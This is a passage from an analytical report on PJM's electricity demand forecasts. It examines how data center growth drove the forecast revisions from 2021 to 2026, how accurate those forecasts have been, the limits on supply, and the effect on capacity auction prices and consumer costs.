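PJM was still lowering its forecasts in 2021, and it adjusted only Dominion's zone for data centers. Micek reported that S&P Global analysts attributed the faster growth in the first few years to recovery from the coronavirus pandemic.

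A year later, PJM (2022) raised its forecast of Dominion's 2032 summer peak by 4,069 MW, or 19 percent. Its forecast of the regional peak for that year rose by only 336 MW, because PJM had cut its forecasts for most other zones, including AEP's by 1,042 MW. PJM now expected Dominion's peak to grow by 5,010 MW over the decade and the whole region's by 5,443 MW.

The revision was more visible in winter, when the cuts elsewhere were smaller. PJM raised its forecast of the regional winter peak for 2031/32 by 5,717 MW. It had also changed how its model handled weather that year, which probably explains some of these shifts.

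The 2023 forecast added data center growth in two more zones, AEP's and Allegheny Power's. The Allegheny Power zone covers parts of Pennsylvania, West Virginia, Maryland and Virginia. The forecast was also the first to use hourly models. The changes were largest for later years. PJM (2023) lowered its forecast of the 2023 summer peak by 293 MW but raised its forecast of the 2028 summer peak by 3,015 MW. In preliminary figures that PJM (2022) had shown its members a month earlier, the 2037 peak was up by 5.6 percent.

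PJM divides its territory into three regions, one of which is Dominion's zone alone. This is how fast it expected the summer peak to grow in each over ten years:

| Region | 2022 forecast | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 2.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| Western, from Chicago to West Virginia | 0.1% | −0.1% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-Atlantic, including New Jersey and most of Pennsylvania | 0.1% | −0.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.2% |

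For 2023 and 2024, the Dominion figure is the highest growth rate PJM reported for any zone, which is almost certainly Dominion's. In the 2023 forecast, peaks were falling in PJM's other two regions, so Dominion's zone accounted for more than all of PJM's net growth.

The 2024 forecast was the first in this series with noticeable growth elsewhere, and data centers were only part of the reason. In December 2023, PJM (2023) listed the main changes, which included adding data centers and port equipment in the Public Service Electric & Gas zone in New Jersey and accounting for the state's order on electrifying buildings. For electric vehicles, PJM switched from state targets and federal projections to S&P Global's forecast. It also changed how it treated extreme cold because its model had underestimated demand in some zones during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022.

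The other changes had a large effect in New Jersey's Jersey Central zone, where PJM had added no data centers. Growth in the winter peak there jumped from 0.3 percent a year in the 2023 forecast to 4.7 percent in the corrected 2024 forecast. Dominion was still expected to have by far the fastest growth in energy use over the whole year, however. Utility Dive reported expected growth of 7.4 percent a year there, compared with 3 percent in the next fastest zone, Metropolitan Edison's in Pennsylvania.

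### How energy growth doubled in 2025

The 2025 forecast included data center growth in ten zones, up from four. The six new zones cover the areas around Chicago (Commonwealth Edison), Philadelphia (PECO), Baltimore, Dayton and the cities of northern Ohio, as well as central and eastern Pennsylvania (PPL).

Most of the additional growth was in the west. Ten-year growth in PJM's summer peak rose from 25.6 GW in the corrected 2024 forecast to 55.8 GW in the 2025 forecast, an increase of about 30 GW. The regional growth rates give a rough idea of where it came from. Applied to peaks of about 76 GW in the western region, 55 GW in the Mid-Atlantic and 23 GW in Dominion's zone, they imply this much extra growth:

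- Western: 76 × (1.030^10 − 1.006^10) = 21 GW
- Mid-Atlantic: 55 × (1.015^10 − 1.007^10) = 5 GW
- Dominion: 23 × (1.063^10 − 1.055^10) = 3 GW

Virginia had driven the earlier revisions but accounted for only about a tenth of this one. Dominion's zone was still growing faster than either of the other regions, but PJM had already forecast most of that growth a year earlier.

A revision of this size is hard to explain without data centers. PJM used the same edition of the appliance data in both forecasts and had already included New Jersey's electrification policy in 2024. Its economic and electric vehicle forecasts were new, but it isn't obvious why either would add 21 GW to the western region and so little elsewhere. Aftab Khan, a PJM executive vice president, also pointed to data centers, describing their growth over the previous two years as exponential.

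PJM raised its summer peak forecast for 2025 by 651 MW and for 2026 by 2,134 MW, so a low starting point did not cause the doubling either. The upward revision grew to 16,010 MW for 2030 and about 30,000 MW, or 17 percent, for 2035. PJM also raised its forecast of net energy for 2035 from about 1,042,000 GWh to 1,328,045 GWh, an increase of 27 percent in one edition. The 2021 forecast had energy use growing by 26,661 GWh over a decade.

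The revisions also show how much the 4.8 percent growth rate depends on the later years. PJM barely changed its forecast for the next two summers, and many of the data centers expected by then would already have been under construction. Nearly all of the revision was to later years, for which utilities were reporting plans.

### Lower until 2032, higher afterward

The 2026 forecast reversed part of that increase for the near term and added to it for the long term. These are the two forecasts of the summer peak, with rounded figures where PJM's report gives only the change or where the year comes from another account:

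| Summer | 2025 forecast | 2026 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 158,937 MW | 156,373 MW | −2,564 MW (−1.6%) |
| 2027 | about 164,000 MW | about 160,000 MW | about −4,000 MW |
| 2028 | about 170,000 MW | about 165,000 MW | −4,414 MW (−2.6%) |
| 2031 | about 193,000 MW | about 191,000 MW | −1,630 MW (−0.8%) |
| 2035 | 209,923 MW | about 217,000 MW | about +7,000 MW (+3.3%) |
| 2040 | about 220,000 MW | about 239,000 MW | about +18,600 MW |

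The 2027 figures are from GridBeyond's *PJM to see long-term load growth*, and the 2035 percentage is from PA Environment Daily's *Utility Dive* (2026), which summarizes Utility Dive's coverage.

Large loads caused less than half of the cut for summer 2026. Most of the rest came from new economic and appliance data. PJM's charts of the revision combine the two, so they don't show how much reflects a weaker economy and how much reflects more efficient appliances.

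The larger cut for 2028 is probably due more to large loads, because PJM excluded projects without firm commitments from its forecast for years before 2030. The cut is much smaller by 2031, when PJM includes such projects but counts only part of their demand.

PJM also made large changes in both directions to its 2031 forecasts for individual zones. According to Utility Dive, it raised that summer's peak by 3.7 GW in the Commonwealth Edison zone, 1 GW in Dayton's and 0.5 GW in PECO's. It lowered the peak by 3.7 GW in AEP's zone, 1.2 GW in the northern Ohio zone and 0.2 GW in the zone around Erie and Altoona. Those six changes almost cancel out, so the region's net cut of 1.6 GW must come mainly from other zones. Dominion's is a likely source, since its forecast ten-year growth rate fell from 6.3 to 5.4 percent.

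Firm commitments may explain some of the increases. Commonwealth Edison and PECO belong to Exelon, and PJM treated every project that Exelon's utilities submitted as firm, so the new rule would not have removed any of those projects. This can't fully explain the increases, because growth slowed in the Baltimore zone, which is also Exelon's.

The later decade, the lower starting point and the higher end point all affected ten-year growth in the summer peak. Taking them one at a time gives:

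1. The 2025 forecast for 2025 to 2035 has growth of 3.1 percent a year.
2. The same forecast for 2026 to 2036 has growth of 2.9 percent, because the new final year falls in the slower period after 2035.
3. Replacing its starting point with the lower one from the 2026 forecast brings growth back to 3.1 percent.
4. Replacing its end point with the higher one from the 2026 forecast gives 3.6 percent.

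The effects of the later decade and the lower starting point therefore cancel out, so the increase in the published growth rate is about equal to the effect of the higher 2036 peak. In this case, the headline growth rates reflect the change in the long-term forecast fairly well, but they don't show the near-term cut.

### Was the AI boom overstated or only delayed?

Bloomberg Law's headline attributed the January 2026 cut to an "overstated AI boom". Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies disagreed, as they thought projects had been delayed and demand for data centers was no weaker. E&E News was nearer to Bloomberg Law's view, attributing the cut to a closer look at which AI data centers were likely to need power.

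The argument that the 2025 forecast was overstated relies on the near-term figures. PJM attributes part of the reduction to its new requirement for firm commitments, which implies that the 2025 forecast counted some projects too readily. But a developer who hasn't signed a commitment may still build, perhaps a few years later. The missing commitment is a good reason to leave a project out of a forecast for 2028, though it is weak evidence that the project will never be built.

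Some of the cut is also unrelated to AI. PJM lowered its forecast of the 2031 peak around Erie and Altoona by 6.1 percent, although it included no data centers there in either edition. The economic and appliance data reduced the summer 2026 forecast by almost as much as large loads did.

AEP's zone is the best example of what Jefferies described. Its peak for 2031 is 10.4 percent lower than in the 2025 forecast, but its ten-year growth rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.3 percent. Demand there still arrives, but later, as one would expect after PJM lengthened the time AEP's unsigned projects would take to reach full power.

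But delay cannot explain the whole revision. If the same projects were coming later, the new forecast would catch up with the old one and stay near it. Instead, it passes the old one after 2032 and is about 18,600 MW higher by 2040. Much of that increase must come from demand that PJM had not counted before. PJM raised its forecast of ten-year growth in the summer peak from 1.6 to 3.9 percent a year in the Commonwealth Edison zone, and from 1.2 to 5.2 percent in Dayton's. It also added data centers in four zones that had none in the 2025 forecast. Those zones cover Washington, Pittsburgh, central New Jersey and the area around Reading and York.

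The revision doesn't show whether the boom was overstated or delayed. PJM's rule on firm commitments would produce a dip followed by a recovery in either case, so the shape of the forecast reflects the rule more than what developers will do.

"Overstated" reasonably describes some of the near-term demand in the 2025 forecast, but it is a poor description of the revision as a whole, since PJM ended up expecting more data centers in the long run. Jefferies was probably closer on the near-term cut. The January 2027 forecast should be a better test, because utilities have since lowered their large load forecasts. If PJM cuts its figures for 2035 as well as 2028, delays of a year or two will no longer be enough to explain the cuts.

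## How accurate is the forecast likely to be?

PJM's forecast is probably close for the next year or two, barring unusual weather. It is much less certain for 2035, because it depends on data centers that developers have not built yet. The 4.8 percent growth rate is more likely to be too high than too low, mainly because the region may not have enough power plants to serve all the new data centers on time. If only half of the expected data center growth occurs, net energy would grow by about 3 percent a year.

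### Too high in the 2010s, too low since

PJM's forecasts were probably a little too high for much of the 2010s. S&P Global (2026) found that for nearly a decade, PJM generally expected annual energy use to grow by less than 60,000 GWh over ten years, or under 1 percent a year. Even that was too high in the second half of the decade, when weather-adjusted demand was falling. These errors were modest, since a forecast of 1 percent annual growth ends up about 5 percent too high if demand stays flat for five years. PJM corrected them slowly and was still cutting its forecast of the summer peak five years ahead in 2021.

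PJM's more recent forecasts have been too low. The table shows roughly how much energy each edition implied for 2026, assuming even growth over its first ten years, and compares it with the 856,075 GWh in the 2026 forecast:

| Forecast | Net energy in 2026 | Compared with the 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 793,000 GWh | 7% lower |
| 2022 | about 806,000 GWh | 6% lower |
| 2023 | about 825,000 GWh | 4% lower |
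| 2024, corrected | about 852,000 GWh | 0.5% lower |

The comparison isn't perfect, because the 856,075 GWh figure is also a forecast. But PJM made it in January 2026, so it should be close to the year's actual total if the weather is normal.

The 2021 forecast was too low by about 63,000 GWh by this measure, or an average of about 7 GW over the year. Data centers that PJM did not expect probably account for much of the gap. The forecast also came out during the pandemic, when the economy was unusually hard to predict.

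PJM was slow to recognize a change in trend in both periods. It expected some growth when demand was falling, then very little growth when demand was about to rise. Those errors don't mean the current forecast is also too low, because PJM is no longer extending a flat trend, and its forecast for 2035 relies much more on developers' plans than on past demand.

### Data centers in July 2025

PJM has begun to check its data center forecasts against actual demand. According to Boyd (2026), in *Data Center Accuracy Report*, it will publish the results every May because people often ask how certain the large load adjustments are. On 29 May 2026, PJM compared the 2025 forecast for July 2025 with what utilities reported for that month:

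| Zone | 2025 forecast | Reported demand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 4,970 MW | 5,563 MW | +593 MW (+12%) |
| AEP | 1,761 MW | 1,726 MW | −35 MW (−2%) |
| Commonwealth Edison | 546 MW | 623 MW | +77 MW (+14%) |
| Public Service Electric & Gas | 289 MW | 255 MW | −34 MW (−12%) |
| Four zones together | 7,566 MW | 8,167 MW | +601 MW (+8%) |

Data centers in these zones used 8 percent more power than PJM had forecast, and nearly all of the difference was in Dominion's zone. This is the best direct evidence that PJM doesn't always overestimate data center demand.

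This test is limited evidence, though, because PJM posted the forecast in January 2025, only six months before July. Most of the data centers that ran in July were already running or nearly finished in January, so the forecast could be accurate for July and still be far off for 2030.

The data also have problems. The utilities supplied the demand figures themselves, in the same submissions that asked PJM to add large loads to the 2026 forecast. Boyd notes that the forecast figures may include some customers other than data centers, in which case PJM underestimated data center demand by a little more than 8 percent. But PJM defines actual demand as the highest value in the month. If the forecast was for the hour of the regional peak, timing could account for some of the difference, although data centers run too steadily for this to explain much.

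The largest gap is that PJM shows no demand records for the other ten zones where it has added data centers to its forecast. For Baltimore, PJM withheld the figure because publishing it would reveal a single customer's demand. PJM expected only about 170 MW of large loads in these ten zones in 2025, but in the 2026 forecast they account for a quarter of all large loads by 2030.

To get from 8.2 GW in July 2025 to the 34 GW that PJM accepted for 2030, data center demand would have to grow by about 33 percent a year. Data center demand in Dominion's zone has grown almost that fast, rising about 31 percent a year from 1,250 MW at the start of 2020 to 5,563 MW in July 2025.

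But Dominion's zone added less than 1 GW a year during that period, and the whole region would now have to add more than 5 GW a year, mostly outside Dominion's zone. If each zone's share matches PJM's 2026 forecast, data center demand would need to grow by about 17 percent a year through 2030 in Dominion's zone and by about 53 percent a year in the rest of PJM. The forecast for Dominion looks fairly safe on this evidence, but there is much less of a record to support the forecast for Pennsylvania, Ohio and Illinois.

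### The record peak of July 2026

The unrestricted peak of 168,158 MW on 2 July 2026 was about 11,800 MW, or 7.5 percent, above PJM's forecast of 156,373 MW for that summer. The weather could account for almost all of the difference.

PJM forecasts the median peak, so even a perfect forecast would be too low in about half of all summers, and much too low in a very hot one.

To find the forecasting error, PJM would have to run its model with the actual weather of early July 2026. If the model then gave, for example, a peak of 167,000 MW, the forecasting error would be about 1,200 MW, and the other 10,600 MW would come from the heat.

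Unexpected data centers cannot explain most of the difference. They would have had to draw 11,800 MW more than PJM forecast, but all the data centers in PJM's July 2025 records drew only 8,167 MW. A 10 percent error in the data center forecast would be around 1,000 MW, which is hard to notice because weather can move the summer peak by ten times as much.

PJM's winter record of about 145,000 MW, set in January 2025, also exceeded the median forecast of about 136,000 MW for that winter. Two peaks above the median are no more surprising than two coin flips that both come up heads. If peaks exceeded the forecast in nine years out of ten, that would be good evidence that PJM was forecasting too low.

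### Reasons to expect fewer data centers

Market analysts have generally expected less data center growth than utilities have. Grid Strategies compared the two in 2025 and estimated that US utilities' forecasts of data center demand were about 25 GW too high. That is a little over a quarter of the 90 GW of growth that utilities linked to data centers.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel cites an even lower estimate from the research firm BloombergNEF, which in April 2025 expected U.S. data center demand to grow by 43 GW, from 35 GW in 2024 to 78 GW in 2035. PJM's 2025 forecast included 48.5 GW of large loads in its own territory by 2032, on top of those already built into the model. The two forecasts can't both be right unless large customers other than data centers make up far more of PJM's total than anyone has suggested.

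BloombergNEF's forecast could be the wrong one. Data center spending has been rising quickly, and a forecast from early 2025 may have missed much of the increase. The Maryland office also cites JPMorgan figures that show capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rising 64 percent, from $211 billion in 2024 to a projected $347 billion in 2025.

The forecast's accuracy also depends on where developers build. The Maryland office argues that they increasingly choose sites based on the available power supply, even far from northern Virginia and central Ohio. It cites a campus of up to 11 GW near Amarillo, Texas, and OpenAI's plans for sites in Texas and New Mexico. These plans show that PJM's share of the national total could fall, but not that developers are abandoning the region, since OpenAI also announced a site in Ohio, inside PJM's territory.

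#### Chips and copper

Developers also need chips. In Stover and Patria (2026), in *LAS Meeting*, a set of slides for PJM's Load Analysis Subcommittee, Charles River Associates reported interim findings from August 2026. The research firm Omdia had assessed the supply of semiconductors for it, and rated how tightly each shortage would limit data centers:

| Period | Shortage | How limiting |
|---|---|---|
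| 2026–27 | A material used in packaging chips, with a gap that reaches 40% by 2028 | Very |
| 2026–27 | Capacity for advanced chip packaging | Moderately |
| 2026–27 | High-performance memory, which makers have already fully allocated | Moderately |
| 2028–32 | The next generation of memory | Very |
| 2028–32 | Specialized factories and workers | Partly |

These shortages are worldwide, not specific to PJM, and they mostly affect how soon developers can fill a building with equipment. Omdia's estimates also rely on its own assumptions where chip makers don't publish figures, and a rating of "very" can't be converted into gigawatts.

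Copper seems less of a problem. The commodities research firm CRU found that copper carries the greatest supply risk of the three metals it studied, mainly from 2027 to 2030, because new mines take years to develop. CRU expects supply to catch up after 2030. Metals are also a small part of the cost of a data center, so developers can afford to pay more for copper than most other buyers. Stover and Patria acknowledge that the real effect could be smaller than their model shows.

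PJM took these limits seriously before it hired the consultant. In December 2025, its chief operating officer, Stu Bresler, said demand for the year beginning in mid-2027 would be "appreciably lower" than in the previous forecast. *PJM to ratchet down projected AI power demand for eastern US* (Behr, 2026) reports that PJM wanted more evidence on how fast developers could build when chips, electronics and specialized construction teams were scarce.

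#### Power plants

The supply of electricity may matter more than the supply of chips. Stover and Patria compared the power plants they expect in PJM with the demand in the 2026 forecast. They started with existing plants, removed those due to retire, and added projects from PJM's queue after allowing for those that developers will probably drop. For later years, they used a model that limits how many gas plants and batteries companies can build each year.

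Capacity falls short of PJM's reserve requirement from 2027/28 onward. The shortfall is largest between 2030 and 2035, at about 30 GW. S&P Global's count also indicates a shortfall, with about 14 GW of planned capacity against nearly 29 GW of growth in peak demand by 2030.

Higher prices would not fix this quickly. A recent gas plant takes about 36 months from turbine order to operation. U.S. buyers placed about 42 percent of the world's turbine orders in 2025, and PJM's territory accounted for about 12 percent of those, or around 5 percent of the world total. Stover and Patria assume these shares will hold and turbine makers will expand by 10 percent a year. The nuclear projects they list for completion by 2031, including the restart of the Crane plant in Pennsylvania, add only about 1,340 MW.

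Local transmission limits can also delay data centers. In Stover and Patria's model, a zone near its power import limit cannot take more data centers until it gets new transmission lines, which takes about four years.

A 30 GW shortfall would be about half of the 59 GW that large loads probably add to the summer peak by 2036 in the 2026 forecast. It wouldn't necessarily keep half of the data centers from ever opening. Margarita Patria, who directs the project, told the subcommittee that developers could increase their demand more slowly, wait for service, supply their own power or move to regions with more room, as reported in S&P Global's *Gas turbine, copper supply seen as near-term data center constraints in PJM* (2026). PJM could also keep connecting data centers and accept a higher risk of blackouts, in which case demand would grow as forecast.

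A data center that generates its own power can make the forecast wrong even if it opens on schedule. PJM's net energy includes only what the grid supplies. If a 500 MW campus covers 300 MW with its own gas engines, the grid supplies the other 200 MW. Stover and Patria expect on-site power to be critical in the near and medium term, partly because it can often avoid the wait for a grid connection.

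#### The utilities' figures

Much of the criticism concerns the sources of PJM's data, because some requests are duplicates and utilities earn a return on new lines. *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, describes some of the forecast demand as illogical and greater than the likely supply. A column in RTO Insider calls the utilities' forecasts "very imprecise" and warns that other customers will pay for demand that doesn't exist.

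These suspicions are reasonable, but neither piece shows how much of the demand is fictitious. The July 2025 figures are some evidence against the harshest version of the argument. Dominion's utilities had a strong incentive to exaggerate, yet data centers in their zone still used more power than PJM had forecast. However, a forecast for 2032 is easier to pad because no one can check it yet.

### The replies

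PJM mainly responds that it no longer accepts the utilities' figures as submitted. In its December 2025 reply to the Maryland office, PJM (2025) pointed to its new rules on firm and non-firm projects, which it said resulted in a "significantly lower forecast".

This answer is good for the years before 2030, but weaker for the 4.8 percent forecast, because PJM made that forecast before it had these rules. It is also weaker for the 2030s. A contract shows that a customer intends to build and has something to lose by withdrawing, but a shortage of turbines or memory chips can still delay a project that has signed everything.

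Jefferies analysts saw PJM's January 2026 cut to its near-term forecast as a sign of delay, according to Utility Dive. They expected the cut to shrink the shortage in the next two capacity auctions by only 3 to 4 GW, leaving the market still short of capacity.

The accuracy of the consultant's work also depends on whether delayed demand comes back. Stover and Patria cap each year's demand at what developers can build, then apply their growth rates to the capped figure. They assume that some of the missing demand disappears for good because of more efficient chips, slower adoption or higher prices. Their method can therefore lower the forecast but never adds the missing demand back later. If Jefferies is right that projects are only delayed, this method will produce forecasts that are too low for the 2030s.

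Others defend a high forecast because planning for too little demand risks power shortages. Synapse Energy Economics, a consulting firm, modeled PJM's supply and demand for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission. PJM aims for shortages on no more than one day in ten years. In Synapse's worst case, they occur on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times as often (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*).

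That is a serious risk, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is accurate. It could justify buying more capacity than PJM expects to need, as insurance. PJM can do that openly with a larger reserve. If it raised the forecast instead, no one could tell how much of the total was expected demand and how much was a safety margin.

The case that PJM's forecast is too low is weaker, but some evidence supports it. Data centers used more power than forecast in July 2025, spending on them has risen faster than many analysts expected, and PJM's forecasts from 2021 to 2023 were all too low for 2026. The 2026 forecast also leaves out most unsigned projects before 2030, some of which will presumably get built. These are reasons to think demand could exceed the forecast for the next few years. They are less persuasive for the early 2030s, when the shortage of power plants is likely to be worst.

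### The evidence from autumn 2026

The most recent evidence points to a lower forecast. According to Jefferies analysts cited by Howland, utilities had lowered their large load figures enough by early November that PJM's planned backstop capacity purchase might shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW.

That drop of about 90 percent could result from a much smaller percentage cut in demand. The purchase is meant to fill the gap between supply and demand, and a small change in either can close most of it. For example, if PJM needed 170,000 MW and had 163,200 MW, cutting demand by less than 4 percent would reduce the purchase from 6,800 MW to 630 MW.

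The utilities' figures and the findings of the consultant, Charles River Associates, are partly independent. Utilities know which customers have signed contracts, while the consultant started from national demand and the limits on supply. Both gave PJM reasons to lower its near-term forecast.

The consultant's work took longer than planned. Stover and Patria's schedule called for final results on 14 October, but the agendas on PJM's *Load Analysis Subcommittee* page list the data center forecast for 2 November and again for 24 November. The materials PJM posted on 19 November for the 24 November meeting included the consultant's forecast but no summary of PJM's own adjustments, which it had planned to present there.

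The 30 GW shortfall may also change. Stover and Patria used PJM's 2026 forecast as a placeholder for demand and planned to replace it with their own. If their forecast includes fewer data centers, the shortfall would be smaller with the same power plants.

### What if only some of the data centers appear?

A simple calculation shows how much the 4.8 percent depends on data centers. New large loads account for an estimated 381,000 to 476,000 GWh of the growth in net energy between 2025 and 2035. If only half of that appears, and the higher estimate is right, net energy in 2035 is:

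1,328,045 − (0.5 × 476,000) = 1,090,045 GWh

That is growth of 2.7 percent a year from the 832,781 GWh forecast for 2025. With the lower estimate it is 3.2 percent. The table applies the same method to other cases and to the 2026 forecast:

| Share of expected large load growth that appears | Growth per year, 2025 forecast | Growth per year, 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter more than expected | 5.5–5.7% | 6.1–6.2% |
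| All of it | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Three quarters | 3.8–4.0% | 4.3–4.4% |
| Half | 2.7–3.2% | 3.3–3.5% |
| None | 0.2–1.3% | 0.7–1.3% |

Every 25 percent of the expected data centers adds about one percentage point to annual growth. Even if only half of them were built, energy use would grow faster than PJM predicted in any of its forecasts from 2021 to 2024.

The middle rows are close to what some outside estimates imply. If PJM's utilities overestimated data centers by as much as Grid Strategies found nationally, a little less than three quarters of the growth would occur. The US Department of Energy estimated that about 15 GW of new data centers would be built in PJM by 2030, half the 30 GW in the 2025 forecast. On this evidence, growth of 3 to 4 percent a year seems more likely than 4.8 percent. However, the outside estimates are more than a year old, and data center spending has been rising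 fast enough to make such estimates outdated.

Delays would affect the ten-year growth rate less. In the 2025 forecast, the summer peak grows by about 4.2 GW a year between 2031 and 2035. If every data center opened two years late, demand in 2035 would be roughly 8.5 GW lower. That is about 74,000 GWh over a year, which would reduce annual growth from 4.8 to 4.2 percent. A two-year delay would affect a forecast for 2030 much more, since PJM expects data centers to be growing faster then.

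Errors in forecasting demand from homes, offices and factories matter even less. If their demand grew 0.5 percentage points faster each year than PJM expects, it would add about 40,000 GWh by 2035. Total annual growth would rise from 4.8 to about 5.1 percent, the same effect as an error of 8 to 10 percent in data center growth.

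## What depends on the forecast being right?

The forecast raises electricity bills before the data centers in it open, because PJM buys capacity ahead of time to cover the peak demand it expects. In its last two main auctions, PJM could not buy enough, and the price hit its cap both times. An overestimate makes customers pay for capacity to serve data centers that may never open, while an underestimate raises the risk of blackouts.

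### From forecast peak to auction price

PJM turns the forecast peak into a reliability requirement, the amount of capacity it needs for the delivery year:

reliability requirement = forecast peak × (1 + reserve margin) × accreditation factor

The reserve margin is the extra capacity that should keep shortages to one day in ten years. The accreditation factor reflects how much of their full capacity plants can be expected to provide when supply is tight. For the 2027/28 delivery year, Langbein (2025), in *27/28 BRA Results*, gives a reserve margin of 20 percent and an accreditation factor of 77.2 percent. Multiplying 1.20 by 0.772 gives 0.926, so the requirement was:

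164,579 MW × 0.926 = 152,400 MW

PJM's capacity requirement is lower than the forecast peak only because PJM counts accredited capacity. Measured in installed capacity, each additional 1,000 MW in the forecast requires 1,200 MW more power plants.

PJM then draws a demand curve, which sets the price it will pay for each amount of capacity. The price is high when supply is below the requirement and falls as supply rises above it. A higher forecast moves the curve toward larger amounts, so PJM pays more for the same plants.

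Suppose plants offer 100,000 MW whatever the price, and PJM pays them $250 per megawatt-day (one megawatt of capacity for one day) when supply equals the requirement. The price falls by $50 for each percentage point by which supply exceeds the requirement, and it is capped at $325.

| Requirement | Supply as a share of it | Price per MW-day | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96,000 MW | 104.2% | $42 | $1.5 billion |
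| 98,000 MW | 102.0% | $148 | $5.4 billion |
| 100,000 MW | 100.0% | $250 | $9.1 billion |
| 102,000 MW | 98.0% | $325 (cap) | $11.9 billion |

The requirement rises by 6 percent and the cost by a factor of almost eight, although PJM buys the same plants every time.

Real supply also barely increases when the price rises. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) includes a simulation of that auction without the price cap. In the simulation, the price rises from $325 to $554.72 in most of the region and the total cost rises by $13.3 billion, but PJM gets only 77 MW more. PJM cautions that companies might have made different offers without a cap.

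The price first jumped in the auction for 2025/26, from $28.92 to $269.92. About 8,500 MW of power plants and paid reductions had gone unsold the year before, but only about 1,000 MW did that year. Data centers were one cause, and PJM's change to how it accredits plants was another.

### Two auctions that fell short

| Delivery year | Forecast peak | Requirement | Capacity compared with requirement | Price per MW-day | Simulated price without cap |
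|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | 159,329 MW | 146,105 MW | +139 MW | $329.17 | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | 164,579 MW | 152,400 MW | −6,623 MW | $333.44 | $529.80 |
| 2028/29 | 165,954 MW | 156,013 MW | −6,831 MW | $325.00 | $554.72 |

The price was at the cap in all three years. The auction for 2027/28, held in December 2025, was the first in which the whole region fell short, according to PJM (2025). PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) shows that it left reserves of 14.8 percent, against a target of 20 percent. The auction for 2028/29, held in July 2026, left reserves of 14.7 percent. PJM later restated the 2027/28 shortfall as 6,517 MW, after allowing for customers who had promised to use less electricity when prices are high.

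PJM used the 2025 forecast, the source of the 4.8 percent figure, for the 2027/28 capacity auction. The forecast peak was 5,250 MW higher than in the previous auction, and Calpine Solutions (2025), an electricity supplier, attributes 5,100 MW of that increase to data centers. Those 5,100 MW raised the requirement by about 4,700 MW. Without them, the shortfall would have been about 1,900 MW.

A month after the auction, PJM cut its forecast for summer 2027 by about 4,000 MW. Using the lower forecast in the auction would have reduced the requirement by about 3,700 MW, so more than half of the shortfall came from demand that PJM had stopped expecting by January. But the lower forecast would probably not have reduced the price. In the 2026/27 auction, PJM had just enough capacity, and without the cap the price would still have risen above it.

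The forecast contributed less to the change in 2028/29. The forecast peak rose by only 1,375 MW, and about two thirds of the increase in the requirement came from a higher accreditation factor. Plants also received more credit, which helped raise the capacity offered by 3,447 MW, so the shortfall hardly changed. To eliminate it, PJM would have had to lower its forecast peak by about 7,300 MW (6,831 ÷ 0.9401), or 4.4 percent. That is a little less than the demand PJM recorded from data centers in July 2025.

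High prices have attracted few new plants so far. New plants and upgrades to existing ones provided 774 MW in the first of the two auctions that fell short and 525 MW in the second. David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, called the first shortfall "unacceptable" and said five or six large plants could fill it, Utility Dive reported. But PJM held these auctions only about 18 and 23 months before their delivery years, and a new gas plant takes about three years to build.

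PJM acknowledges that the cap may also discourage construction. The cap came from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. The market monitor estimates that it saved $13.1 billion over its first two auctions, according to Utility Dive. Adding the savings from PJM's simulation for 2028/29 would bring the total to about $26 billion. In January 2026, the White House and the governors of PJM's states called for extending the cap, Utility Dive reported. It now also covers the 2029/30 auction.

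Doubts about the forecast can also deter investors. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator, finds that investment is unappealing partly because it is uncertain how fast data center demand will grow. A company deciding whether to build a plant has to guess whether the customers in the forecast will be there when it opens.

### What data centers add to the cost

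PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity in the 2028/29 auction at $325 per megawatt per day, or $16.4 billion for the year. Customers do not pay the auction price for all of that capacity, because some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts.

A household that pays the capacity price and uses 3 kilowatts at the peak needs about 2.8 kilowatts of accredited capacity. That capacity costs about $335 a year at $325 per megawatt-day, and would cost about $30 a year at the 2024/25 price of $28.92.

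Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, estimates how much data centers add to capacity auction costs by calculating what each auction would have cost without them in the forecast peak. It attributes to them $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for 2025/26, and $23.1 billion of $47.2 billion, or 49 percent, over the first three auctions. The 2028/29 auction added $6.3 billion, which brought the data center total to $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent (Howland 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

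Data centers account for only about 5 percent of PJM's peak demand, but their share of the cost is much larger because they raise the price of every megawatt, including those that serve homes. The estimate also includes what data centers pay for their own capacity, so not all of it is shifted onto other customers.

Much of the 2025/26 cost came from demand that was still a forecast. According to RTO Insider, the market monitor found that forecast data centers alone raised the auction's total by 115 percent, from about $6.8 billion to $14.7 billion.

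The estimate is good evidence that data centers were a major cause of the higher prices, but not that they were the only one. In a tight market, any change of a few gigawatts can move the total cost by billions of dollars. Removing data centers would have lowered the price, and so would keeping a few large plants open. Calculating the effect of each cause in the same way could produce shares that add up to more than 100 percent.

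Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame PJM in *Full of Cold Air*. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of the grid, so they have a commercial interest in the criticism. Their estimate and the market monitor's could both be right, because the two measure different changes to the same auctions.

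### What the blackout warning meant

Many of the news stories that quoted the 4.8 percent forecast in January 2026 also warned of rolling blackouts, which are deliberate, temporary power cuts. When demand is about to exceed supply and other measures have failed, the grid operator orders utilities to disconnect some customers to prevent a larger, uncontrolled outage. The utilities rotate the cuts among neighborhoods.

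The warning described a risk, and PJM did not predict blackouts on any particular date. The first delivery year with a shortfall starts in June 2027. According to PJM's report on the 2028/29 auction, a shortfall means "slimmer reserves" and more risk, but PJM may still be able to serve everyone.

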